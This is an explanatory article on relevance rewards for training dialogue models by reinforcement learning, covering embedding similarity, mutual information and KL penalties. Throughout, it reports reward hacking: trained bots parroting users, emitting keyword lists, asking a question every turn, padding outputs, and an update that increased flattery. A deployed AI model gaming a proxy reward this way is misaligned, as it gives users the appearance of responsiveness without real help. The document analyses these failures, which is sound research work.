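# Relevance and coherence rewards for keeping dialogue models on topic

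## What a relevance reward is and what it should measure

A dialogue model is a language model that takes in a conversation so far and produces the next reply. Developers usually train a network to imitate large amounts of text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model's replies are scored and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A relevance reward, or relevance term, is the part of that score that measures how well a reply fits the conversation. Designers have based it on word-vector similarity, information theory, classifiers and, more recently, evaluations by other language models. All of these are proxies for a human judgment that the reply responded to what the person said, and training can raise the proxy score without improving the reply.

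### How the training works

The context *c* is the conversation so far, and *y* is a candidate reply. Given *c*, the model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy and write it π_θ(y|c), where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. A reward function turns a context and a reply into a single number, r(c, y).

How much of the conversation to include in *c* is a design choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016), an early attempt to train an open-ended chatbot this way, uses only the previous two turns, while *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the entire dialogue. Both treat a whole utterance as one action. But the network generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the designer must also decide where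 in the sequence to give the reward. *SocialRL* (2026) gives no reward for tokens within a turn and the full reward once the utterance is finished.

The usual way to improve the policy is a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\Big[\big(r(c,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid c)\Big]$$

Here J is the expected reward and b is a baseline, an estimate of a typical reply's reward. The algorithm samples replies from the policy, scores them, and shifts θ so that replies scoring above b become more probable and those scoring below it become less probable. Li and colleagues trained a second network to predict b. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses the average score of several replies to the same context. If four sampled replies score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the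 average is 0.5, so the update makes the first two more probable and the other two less probable.

With that kind of baseline, only reward differences between replies to the same context affect training. A relevance term that gives all four replies the same bonus therefore has no effect, however large the bonus. A relevance term also can't teach the policy to prefer a reply it never samples.

Most dialogue systems add a second ingredient, the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective:

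$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

The reference model π_ref is typically a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the penalty is applied to each token and equals β times the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. If the policy gives a token probability 0.4 and the reference model gave it 0.1, the penalty is β × log 4, or about 1.4β.

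The reason to accept this drawback is that reward functions have errors a policy can exploit. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained small chatbots on a mixture of rewards that included asking questions and drawing longer conversations out of users. Without a KL penalty, one bot asked a question in every utterance and ran to the 30-token maximum each time, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?" People rated the three variants without the penalty between 1.6 and 1.9 out of 7 for quality, and the three with it between 2.3 and 2.6. This was a real gain, though from a very low base. The penalty kept the language plausible but couldn't correct the reward, and the penalised models were rated no higher for quality than the model they had started from.

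Since then, developers of reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty, according to Lambert, who teaches a course on this stage of training. But those models train on tasks where a program can verify the answer, which isn't possible for relevance. Recent conversational systems, including the one in *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026), have tended to keep some form of the penalty.

### The loop around the training

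All of this happens within a slower loop in which people talk to the current model and rate it, the developers use what they learn to change the reward and train again, and people talk to the new version. Jaques and colleagues ran a small version of this loop. They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected 14,232 pairs of user input and reply, and trained new models on that batch. They then put the new models online, where 90 paid workers gave 718 ratings.

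*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop at Meta, across 15 versions of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, annotators compare and rate replies, and the team retrains reward models on their judgments, updates the chatbot and, after launch, tests it on live users for a week. Of the eight versions released after launch, seven raised engagement. The exception was version 12. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%. Meta was optimising for engagement, not relevance, so the case is weak evidence about any particular relevance term, but it does show that the live test revealed a problem the training score had hidden.

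### Why designers add a relevance term

Relevance rewards were originally meant to discourage generic replies, which would fit almost any context. Li and colleagues observed that models trained only to imitate text tend to answer "I don't know" regardless of the input. They traced this to the training data, where such replies are very frequent and compatible with a huge range of contexts. A model that must predict the next turn does well by choosing a reply that is rarely wrong. The KL penalty doesn't discourage these replies, since the reference model already gives them high probability and the policy can produce them with almost no penalty.

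The problem is older than neural networks. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) describes how ELIZA, the rule-based chatbot of 1966, searched the user's message for a keyword and, when it found none, gave a generic reply or copied an earlier sentence from the conversation. Generic replies and copying both recur throughout the history of relevance rewards. Current models rarely say "I don't know" to everything, but they still produce a milder form of generic reply, the templated reply, which uses phrases that recur across responses or conversations. Nie and colleagues list templated replies among their most frequent failures and always ask annotators to flag them.

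A designer could skip relevance terms and train directly on people's overall verdicts, but it is hard to collect enough of them. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply the policy samples, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls training by live conversation with people "exceedingly tedious", particularly early on, when the policy produces mostly nonsense. Jaques and colleagues gave users buttons for voting on individual replies, but users seldom pressed them. A bot trained on those votes scored 2.14 for quality, against 2.47 for one trained on the sentiment of users' messages. The error bars overlap, so this is weak evidence that votes make a worse reward. The evidence that votes are scarce is stronger. Today developers mostly get around the shortage by training a reward model on human comparisons and using it to score the remaining replies.

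Some evidence also suggests that relevance is worth rewarding. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, had people chat with twelve bots and rate several qualities. Ratings of overall quality correlated most strongly with ratings of contingency, meaning how far a bot's replies depended on and responded to what the user had said. Users also tended to leave when the bot's replies were semantically far from their own messages. But the bots were poor, with average quality between 2.0 and 2.9 out of 7, so we can't tell from these data whether contingency would matter as much among models that seldom lose track of the conversation.

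In practice the relevance term joins others in a weighted sum:

$$R(c,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(c,y)$$

Each r_i scores one property, and w_i is the weight on that score. Li and colleagues combined three terms and gave half the total weight to coherence with the context. StepAudio 2.5 uses overall preference as its main signal and adds rubric scores for properties such as coherence across turns and faithfulness to what the user said earlier.

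A term's influence on the total reward depends on both its weight and how much its score varies across the sampled replies. Suppose a term with weight 0.5 varies only between 0.70 and 0.72, while a term with weight 0.1 runs from 0 to 1. The second moves the total ten times as much. Adding a term can also weaken the influence of existing ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward that had been holding flattery in check.

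### Five replies to one question

We can compare the different scores using an invented exchange. A user writes, "My sister just moved to Lisbon and I'm visiting her in May. Is it worth hiring a car?" The policy samples five replies.

| Reply | Kind | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | Useful | "Not for the city, since trams cover it, but a car helps for the coast." |
| B | Parroting | "Your sister just moved to Lisbon and you're visiting her in May." |
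| C | Word list | "Lisbon, sister, May, car, visiting, trips." |
| D | Generic | "Great question, it really depends on what you want." |
| E | Off topic | "I've been learning to bake bread." |

Parroting means repeating or closely paraphrasing the context instead of answering it. Nearly anyone would pick A, but it is hard to write a rule that also picks A, because "on topic" covers at least four different properties.

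In the loosest sense, a reply is relevant if it shares the question's subject. A, B and C all do, and B and C arguably do so more thoroughly than A, which never mentions Lisbon, the sister or May. A much stricter test is whether the reply answers what the user asked, and only A does. "Only for day trips" would also be a decent answer, though it has hardly a word in common with the question.

A reply can also follow from the previous turn without answering it. "Will you be leaving the city much?" doesn't answer the user's question about the car, but it is a sensible next move and might lead to better advice than reply A. Reply D follows only weakly because it would make sense after almost any question, so raters who care about contingency should mark it down.

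The last meaning of relevance is that a reply fits the whole conversation. If the user had said ten turns earlier that they had no driving licence, Reply A would still share the subject, answer the question and follow from the last message, but it would be a bad reply. A term that reads only the last two turns cannot detect this, so Li and colleagues ruled out this meaning of relevance when they chose their context, before they wrote any reward.

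None of the four means "never change the subject". *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) argues that good conversation balances staying on topic with changing it. Its example of a bad change is a bot that hears "My grandfather died last month" and asks whether the user has any pets. Other changes are good. If someone writes "I can't talk about this exam any more", the kind reply is about something else. If someone asks how to get wine out of a carpet and mentions a crushing pain in the chest, the reply needs to address the pain. Both replies follow from what the user said, but a term that rewards only a shared subject would push the policy away from the first and quite possibly from the second.

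### The questions raters answer

Since the relevance term stands in for human judgment, the wording of the human questions matters. These are the ones that bear most closely on it:

| Aspect | What raters judge | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency, one reply at a time | "Which response is more related to the conversation context?" | Ghandeharioun and colleagues |
| Contingency, after a live chat | Relatedness of the bot's replies, on a 7-point scale | Jaques and colleagues |
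| Listening | "How much did the user seem to pay attention to what you said?" | See and colleagues |
| Making sense | "How often did this user say something which did NOT make sense?" | See and colleagues |
| Templated reply | Whether the reply uses a pattern that recurs across responses or conversations | Nie and colleagues |

In See and colleagues' questions, "the user" means the rater's conversation partner, usually a bot. Raters answer on a four-point scale, which for the listening question runs from "Always ignored what I said" to "Always paid attention to what I said".

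Ratings depend heavily on whether the raters take part in the conversation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues show a bot that answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks fine as a single exchange, but in a live chat the same bot apologised over and over. Raters who compared isolated replies barely agreed with one another. Their median Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 on one dataset and 0.12 on the other.

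Listening also differs from enjoyment. See and colleagues varied how often their bot asked questions, and raters enjoyed it most when about 66% of its utterances contained one, but thought it listened best at about 49%. In another part of the study, the researchers read 100 examples themselves and chose a setting that made the bot less likely to ignore the user. Crowdworkers then rated that bot a slightly worse listener than the version without the adjustment, 3.27 against 3.37 out of 4. That gap is small compared with the spread of individual ratings, but the drop in the bot's score for making sense, from 3.73 to 3.49, is harder to dismiss. See and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers were less tolerant of slightly garbled replies than the researchers were, and more tolerant of generic, irrelevant ones.

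## Rewarding similarity to the conversation

The adjustment that disappointed See and colleagues' crowdworkers made the bot more likely to use words related to the user's last message. Developers have also used that kind of relatedness as a reward. They pass the context and the reply through an encoder, a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), and score the reply by how nearly the two vectors point in the same direction. This score, called embedding similarity, is probably the easiest relevance term to build, since it needs no human labels and developers can compute it for every reply the policy samples. Its flaw, whichever encoder they choose, is that the text most similar to a message is the message itself.

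### Computing the score

The designer picks an encoder f and usually leaves it unchanged while the policy trains. For each sampled reply, the program computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$r_{\text{sim}}(c,y)=\cos\big(f(c),f(y)\big)=\frac{f(c)\cdot f(y)}{\lVert f(c)\rVert\,\lVert f(y)\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point apart.

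The encoders differ a good deal, but none was built to recognise a good answer to a question. See and colleagues took a weighted average of word vectors. A plain average ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Jaques and colleagues used InferSent, a network that encodes whole sentences and was trained to tell whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, chose the Universal Sentence Encoder because earlier research had found that it agreed better with human judgments of dialogue quality.

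The other choice is how many turns to compare. All three teams compared the reply only with the other speaker's latest message. This makes the score erratic after short messages. If the user writes "Why?", the message's vector contains almost nothing about the subject, and a good explanation may get a low score. Encoding the last ten turns together would fix that, but the vector would then blend every subject in those turns, and replies about old subjects would still score well after the user had moved on. If the ten turns included the bot's own, the bot could also score well by repeating itself.

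### Why copies and word lists win

For the question about hiring a car in Lisbon, an encoder might give the five replies the illustrative scores below. The last column shows each score minus the average of the five, 0.54, as a training algorithm with a group-average baseline would calculate it. Training makes replies with positive numbers in that column more probable.

| Reply | Similarity | Relative to average |
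|---|---|---|
| A, useful | 0.62 | +0.08 |
| B, parroting | 0.93 | +0.39 |
| C, word list | 0.81 | +0.27 |
| D, generic | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| E, off topic | 0.08 | −0.46 |

The term treats D and E as designers want, but it has a problem at the top of the ranking, where it encourages B almost five times as strongly as A.

Reply B scores higher because it nearly copies the context, and a word-for-word copy always has a cosine of 1, the maximum. It falls short of 1 only because it changes the pronouns and leaves out the question about the car. A useful reply has to add something the question lacks. Additions like the trams and the coast in reply A tend to turn its vector away from the question's vector, which lowers the similarity.

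C wins for a slightly different reason. In a weighted average of word vectors, common words such as "my" and "is" usually count for little, so the question's vector depends mainly on "Lisbon", "sister", "May" and "car". C lists those words and little else, and its lack of grammar doesn't affect the average. Encoders that process whole sentences do take account of word order, but they were probably trained on few lists like C and may not score them low.

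The score also depends very little on whether an answer is right. "Yes, hire a car" and "No, don't hire a car" share most of their words, and encoders often give such pairs similar embeddings.

Training makes this worse. Suppose the policy has learned to produce B and C more often, and its next five samples are two copies of B, two of C and one of A. The average reward is now 0.82. Reply A still scores 0.62, which is 0.20 below the average, so the update makes the only useful reply less probable. At the start of training, the same reward function made A slightly more probable.

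A KL penalty slows this down. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the original model was 100 times more likely to produce A than B, whose similarity is 0.31 higher. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B over A by about 22, which leaves A about 4.5 times more likely. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 490, and B becomes about 5 times more likely than A. The designer therefore has to set β high enough to limit parroting, but this also limits any good the similarity reward could do.

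### Turning up relatedness without training

See and colleagues tested the effect of similarity on people without any reinforcement learning. They left the trained network alone and changed how it chose words, a technique called weighted decoding. At each step they took the network's log-probability for every possible next word and added a bonus:

$$\text{score}(\text{word})=\log P(\text{word}\mid\text{text so far})+w\cdot\cos(\text{word},\ \text{user's last message})$$

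With w at zero the bot behaves normally. As w grows, relatedness increasingly overrides the network's own sense of which word should come next.

They had first tried a gentler method, labelling each training reply with its similarity to the previous message and training the network to produce replies that matched a requested label. This barely worked for similarity, which depends on both the reply and the message before it, although the same method worked for question marks and generic wording, which are properties of the reply alone.

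In their example of weighted decoding, a user asks whether the bot often goes to get coffee. With no bonus, the bot answers "I do, when I am not playing the piano", which has a similarity of −0.02. At weight 5 it gives a natural reply, "I do, usually at starbucks", with a similarity of 0.40. At weight 8 it answers "Not usually, especially when you drink latte", at 0.59, and at weight 11 "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc.", at 0.72. This last answer is a real counterpart of reply C. The bonus applies to each word separately, so every extra drink gets its own bonus. A reward for the whole reply might not produce quite the same list.

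Here too, the relatedness bonus made the bot parrot the user's last message, so See and colleagues had to forbid it from reusing any pair of adjacent words from the user's earlier messages. They also banned repeated pairs within a reply. Even without the relatedness bonus, these bans raised the listening score from 3.10 to 3.21 and the score for making sense from 3.58 to 3.70.

More than 100 crowdworkers then chatted with each version of the bot. The scores below are adjusted for differences between raters, so they differ slightly from the raw averages given earlier.

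| Weight | Similarity | Making sense | Listening | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 3.12 | 2.73 | 2.45 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.70 | 3.21 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 3.41 | 3.13 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.12 | 2.90 | 2.42 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.63 | 2.49 | 2.06 |

No weight did better than a weight of zero on any of these questions. The negative weight, which pushed the bot away from the user's subject, did a lot of harm, so relatedness clearly matters to people. But positive weights, which pushed the bot to be more related than it already was, didn't help, and larger ones did steadily more harm.

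One likely reason is that the bot's average similarity was already 0.17 before the bans on copying, the same as for human replies in the dataset. By weight 5, it was already more than twice that. Yet See and colleagues also report that their original bot frequently ignored what people said. The average may not show this, since a bot that repeats some messages and ignores others can still match the human average.

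See and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers judged garbled replies more harshly than the researchers did, but they also suggest that the score dropped at weight 5 because the more responsive bot took more risks by using rarer words. They cite a rise in its rare-word score from 0.178 to 0.197. But their full results give 0.178 at both weights 0 and 5, and the score jumps to 0.300 only at weight 13. Rare words may therefore help to explain the collapse at the highest weight, but probably not the first drop. A simpler possibility is that the bonus interfered with the network's grammar, since fluency fell from 3.55 to 3.35 between weights 0 and 5.

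If that is right, the experiment is a slightly unfair test of similarity as a reward. Weighted decoding makes a network use words it hasn't learned to use together, whereas reinforcement learning can train it to produce fluent sentences that score well. The results are good evidence that people don't want much more similarity than ordinary conversation contains, but weaker evidence about what a trained policy would do.

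### Why a correlation isn't enough

The evidence for this reward comes largely from conversations people had already rated. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the 100 best-rated conversations with the 100 worst and found that the bot's replies were more similar to the user's messages in the best ones. They then combined several similarity measures with measures of sentiment and engagement in a formula, fitted it to human ratings, and applied it to conversations that each bot held with itself. The formula's scores for the bots correlated with people's ratings of them at above 0.7, compared with below 0.5 for earlier automatic measures.

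Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned against using such a measure as a reward without precautions. They had designed the formula to evaluate finished models, and they recommended that anyone optimising it have the bot talk to a different model or a frozen copy of itself, or add a classifier that distinguishes real conversations from generated ones. They also noted that keeping similarity extremely high when a bot talks to itself can backfire by making its replies less varied.

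A similarity score that correlates well with human judgment in existing logs can still be a bad reward, because training changes which replies a bot gives. Suppose the logs contain only replies like A, D and E from the Lisbon example. Their similarity scores are 0.62, 0.24 and 0.08, and most people would rank them in the same order, so the correlation looks excellent. Replies like B and C are missing because bots not trained for similarity rarely produce them. Training on the score rewards the bot for producing them, even though their scores are wrong.

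Similarity may also be a result of a good conversation rather than a cause of it. A bot that understands what the user meant will tend to mention the same things. Users may stick to one subject when a conversation is going well, which would raise similarity without the bot doing anything better. In either case, forcing similarity upwards would not improve the conversation.

A follow-up by the same group came close to testing this. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) began with 30 possible rewards and compared each one's scores on replies that users had voted up, voted down or left alone. They kept only the rewards that matched the votes well, including two measures of similarity between the user's message and the bot's reply, one based on words and the other on the Universal Sentence Encoder. They then trained a separate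 bot on each reward. Although the sentence encoder measure had matched the votes well, the bot trained on it got the second-lowest total rating of the eight.

### Bots trained on similarity

In the original 2019 experiment, Jaques and colleagues rewarded similarity because psychologists had linked paraphrasing and matching another person's style to good conversation, and because the chatbots of the time lost the topic within a few turns. They trained eight bots, each on one reward with a KL penalty. The similarity bot came last, with a total of 12.43 across five 7-point ratings and 1.93 for quality. The best bot, trained on the sentiment of users' messages, got a total of 15.40.

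The intervals around these numbers overlap, even between the best and the worst, so the ranking could easily be partly luck. The similarity bot came fourth on relatedness, the quality that the reward was meant to improve, with 2.11 in a range of 1.93 to 2.42. Its diversity rating was the second lowest, which fits a bot that has settled on a narrow range of high-scoring replies. But it isn't clear that the bot had learned to raise similarity, and a bot that fails to learn its reward can also get bad ratings. Jaques and colleagues found that the bots trained on questions and user sentiment clearly did better on their own rewards with new users, but that the results for the others were less clear.

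The KL penalty made a clearer difference in a separate comparison, which included the bot that asked a question at every turn. The reward there mixed seven terms and gave similarity about 14% of the weight. Raters scored relatedness between 1.84 and 1.98 for the three variants without a KL penalty, and between 2.31 and 2.49 for the three with one. The question reward was easier to earn than the similarity reward, since a question word and a question mark were enough to earn it in full. The similarity-only bot came last even though it had the KL penalty throughout.

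Jaques and colleagues grouped similarity with laughter and longer conversations, as a reward that depends on getting a positive response from the user. They singled out question-asking as the one a bot could easily exploit by itself. This grouping is hard to defend because the similarity score depends only on the bot's answer and the user's message, which is already fixed when the bot answers. A bot can raise its score by copying that message, whatever the user does next. The 2020 follow-up uses a better label for similarity, "interaction reward", but still leaves it out of the list of rewards that the model can optimise alone. A developer who trusted either grouping might watch for exploitation of the question reward but not the similarity reward.

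The follow-up also makes it harder to blame similarity in general. It used a larger set of logs, with 45,179 exchanges after filtering, and 80 new raters. The bot trained on the sentence encoder's similarity got a relatedness rating of 2.03 and a total of 12.85. The bot trained on word similarity got a relatedness rating of 2.45 and a total of 14.60, the second highest of the eight. This is odd, because rewarding matching words encourages copying at least as directly as rewarding matching sentence vectors. The intervals overlap again, so the gap may be noise, but if it is real, the choice of measure matters a great deal.

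All eight bots scored below the total of 16.03 that raters gave an ordinary dialogue model trained without reinforcement learning. The largest gap was in diversity, where that model scored 4.05 and the best of the eight bots scored 3.05. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the logs were too small and that the bots had settled on a few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards. So the training method, which hurt the other bots too, probably explains some of the similarity bots' low scores.

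Saleh and colleagues avoided the shortage of logs by having their model talk to a frozen copy of itself, in conversations of seven utterances. They tried five rewards, each with two training methods. The word-level method adjusts the probability of each word in the reply. The utterance-level method makes use of a vector that the model draws before it starts writing and that represents the reply as a whole. It adjusts how the model draws that vector, as well as how it chooses the words. About 100 crowdworkers then chatted with the bots and rated their contingency out of 7:

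| Reward | Word-level training | Utterance-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 2.73 | 2.22 |
| Positive sentiment | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| Low toxicity | 2.55 | 2.64 |
| Little repetition | 2.30 | 2.84 |
| Asking questions | 2.31 | 2.88 |

The similarity reward has the best score in the word-level column and the worst score in the whole table, so someone who saw only one column would form a confident but mistaken view of it.

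Similarity may help in small amounts but hurt in large ones. Saleh and colleagues report that the utterance-level method raised similarity more during training, yet people found the resulting bot less responsive. This explanation would also fit the results from weighted decoding. But it rests on a comparison of two bots, with no error bars in the table, and the utterance-level similarity bot also got lower ratings for quality and fluency. Its published chats also don't look like parroting. When a user mentions listening to Ed Sheeran, the bot asks about the genre and then asks for recommendations.

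The effect of the question reward also depends on the training method. It produced the highest quality rating in the table (3.27) with utterance-level training, but the lowest (2.39) with word-level training because the bot had learned to repeat a single question. Testing a reward with only one algorithm therefore reveals little about the reward alone.

We also can't tell whether either similarity bot improved on the model it started from. That model got 2.47 for contingency, which falls between 2.22 and 2.73, but Saleh and colleagues measured it in a separate study. That study also shows that a bot can score high on similarity without responding well. A Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, had high similarity to users' messages without being trained for it, but its contingency rating was only 2.34, below the starting model's. In one published chat, a user asks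 the bot what music it listens to, and the bot asks what kind of stuff the user listens to. After the user answers, the bot repeats its question, staying on topic without responding to anything the user said.

### Similarity rewards for large language models

Every bot in these experiments was weak by current standards. Large language models can easily write a fluent sentence about coffee, so they might earn a similarity reward in better ways, or at least exploit it less obviously. There is little direct evidence on this, partly because most recent work has changed what the score compares.

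Recent systems usually compare the output with a reference answer. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) rewards a small model for producing text close to what a stronger model wrote for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a reference text to help a model learn a language that has little training data. Using a reference removes the reward's worst flaw, because the top score now goes to a good answer instead of a copy of the user's message.

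References suit dialogue less well, because one message can have many good replies. "Only for day trips" answers the Lisbon question, but its vector may not be close to that of a reference about trams and the coast. A language model judge can compare a reply with a reference more flexibly, but it takes more compute.

Techniques that work with references can also do damage if a designer moves them to the context. The low-resource-language system gives no reward below a threshold τ and stretches the rest of the scale:

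$$R=\begin{cases}0 & s\le\tau\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & s>\tau\end{cases}$$

Here s is the cosine. When s compares an output with a reference, the formula concentrates training on differences between outputs that are already adequate. With τ at 0.5, the Lisbon scores become 0.24 for A, 0.62 for C and 0.86 for B. The gap between the useful reply and the parroting one doubles, from 0.31 to 0.62.

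Subtracting a baseline looks more promising for dialogue. *Shaping Explanations* (2025), which trains a model to write explanations, found that cosines between explanations were generally high, whatever their content. It therefore subtracts a comparison with an average vector from the dataset. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same idea to train a model to write statements of consensus that keep their meaning when someone has planted malicious instructions in the input. Its average comes from 3,000 ordinary statements. In both cases the reward has this form, where v_out is the output's vector, v_target is the reference's, v_avg is the average and k is a scaling factor:

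$$R=k\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{out}},v_{\text{target}})-\cos(v_{\text{out}},v_{\text{avg}})\big]$$

A dialogue version would use the context as the target and an average reply as the baseline. A generic reply such as D would then score lower because it resembles so many others, which would help with the problem that relevance rewards were meant to solve. It would not penalize B, which is close to the context and unlike most other replies.

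*Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025), the closest recent counterpart to the early experiments, trains a model to reply to people seeking mental health support. It uses semantic similarity to measure contextual relevance, to favour replies that address a patient's own concerns over generic interventions. The similarity score is one of several rewards, including one for text quality, so we can't infer its effect from the whole system's performance. The text-quality reward should discourage word lists, but a fluent paraphrase of what the patient had just said could still score well on both.

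In that setting, some paraphrasing is welcome. Rephrasing a person's concern is a recognised way to show that one has listened, and it was one of the reasons Jaques and colleagues gave for rewarding similarity. But the score doesn't fall when the bot paraphrases more than it needs to, so a bot that paraphrased every message and never added anything would still score highly.

Recent models outside dialogue have exploited matching rewards in similar ways. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions a person is expressing. The score ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalized and gave the model more chances to match the right answer. The model produced long lists of emotion words until the researchers added a length penalty. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards a model for writing critiques that match those of human reviewers. When the score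 counted how many of the human points the model had covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. When the score also included precision, longer training led the model to repeat identical critiques.

These scores show that word lists and repetition can still earn a matching reward, even for models with better language skills. But they aren't cosines, and neither task is a conversation, so they aren't evidence that a large dialogue model would parrot its users. In conversation, a capable model would probably be subtler. It might give reply A but open with "How lovely that you're visiting your sister in Lisbon in May!", which raises the similarity and sounds friendly but tells the user nothing new. Raters who see that opening once may well like it.

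## Rewarding mutual information between reply and context

Subtracting an average text from a similarity score lowers the score of replies that would fit any conversation. Dialogue researchers had made much the same correction years earlier, using probabilities instead of vectors. Their score, mutual information, measures how much a reply helps predict the conversation it came from. A generic reply helps very little, so it scores badly. The drawback is that copying the message gets the highest score.

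### What the score measures

For a single context and reply, the score is the pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c;y)=\log p(y\mid c)-\log p(y)=\log\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

Here p(y|c) is the probability of the reply in this context, and p(y) is its probability across all contexts. Mutual information is the average of this quantity over all pairs of contexts and replies.

Suppose people say "I don't know" once in every 1,000 turns, both in general and after one particular question. The two probabilities are equal, so the PMI is zero. A more specific answer might have a probability of one in a million after that question but one in ten billion in general. It is 10,000 times more likely after the question, so its PMI is about 9.2. A chatbot that picks the most probable reply will say "I don't know", while one that picks the reply with the highest PMI will give the specific answer.

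Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, brought this idea to neural chatbots. They added a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1, to control how heavily the score penalises common replies:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid c)-\lambda\log p(y)$$

The second term penalises ordinary, fluent wording as well as generic replies, so the chatbot sometimes produced ungrammatical sentences. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by applying the penalty only to the first few words, because those words largely determine how a sentence continues and the grammatical errors tended to come later.

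### Why a backward model appears

The same score has a second form, which most later work uses. Bayes' rule gives log p(y) = log p(y|c) + log p(c) − log p(c|y). Substituting this into the score gives:

$$\log p(y\mid c)-\lambda\log p(y)=(1-\lambda)\log p(y\mid c)+\lambda\log p(c\mid y)-\lambda\log p(c)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the reply, so it can't affect which reply to a given context scores best. In reinforcement learning, a group-average baseline cancels it. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the ordinary probability of the reply and p(c|y), the probability of the context given the reply. The second probability measures how well someone who saw only the reply could guess what the other person had said.

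A backward model is a network that estimates p(c|y). Developers train it on the same message-reply pairs as the chatbot, but swap each pair so that it learns to predict the message from the reply. The chatbot then samples several replies to a new message, and the backward model calculates the probability of that message given each reply. The backward model needs the complete reply for this calculation, so it can't easily guide the chatbot word by word.

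The developers can use the score to rerank the samples and show the user the highest-scoring one, which leaves the chatbot unchanged, or they can train the chatbot with the score as a reward. The coherence term in Li, Monroe and colleagues' 2016 reward included a backward probability of this kind.

When λ is 1, the score is the full pointwise mutual information, and the ordinary probability of the reply drops out of the second form. The score then favours natural replies only to the extent that they help the backward model.

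### Choosing replies with the score

Li and colleagues used the score only to choose replies, not to train the chatbot, because training with it would have meant retraining the network for every value of λ. They applied the version that subtracts log p(y) word by word as the chatbot wrote, and used the backward model to rerank complete replies. The candidates came from a beam search that kept the 200 most probable partial replies at each step. The chatbot was trained mainly on 23 million snippets of Twitter conversation. Reranking with the backward model raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. It also raised distinct-2, the number of different pairs of adjacent words divided by the total number of words, from 0.107 to 0.270.

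On film subtitles, the backward model helped less. BLEU rose from 1.28 to 1.44, compared with 1.74 for the version that subtracts log p(y). The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but in practice the probabilities come from separately trained networks and the searches work differently. The standard subtitle model also gave so many generic replies that a reranker could do little to improve them, with four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", making up 32% of its output.

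Crowdworkers who compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages preferred the reranked ones, with an average gain of 0.11 over the original model and a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.14. But their instructions were to prefer specific replies to generic ones, which is roughly what the method maximises. Raters in a separate test gave the reranked replies 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but they didn't rate the original model's replies, so the score has no baseline.

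### Training on the score

Reranking can't teach a chatbot to produce better candidates. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, therefore moved mutual information into training. The difficulty is that the true p(c|y) depends on the policy's own behaviour, and nobody can calculate it exactly. They used a lower bound:

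$$I(c;y)\;\ge\;H(c)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(c\mid y)\big]$$

H(c) measures how varied the contexts are, which training doesn't change, and q is the backward model. The bound holds for any q and tightens as q approaches the true backward probabilities. Training can therefore use log q(c|y) as the policy's reward, and raising the average reward raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information.

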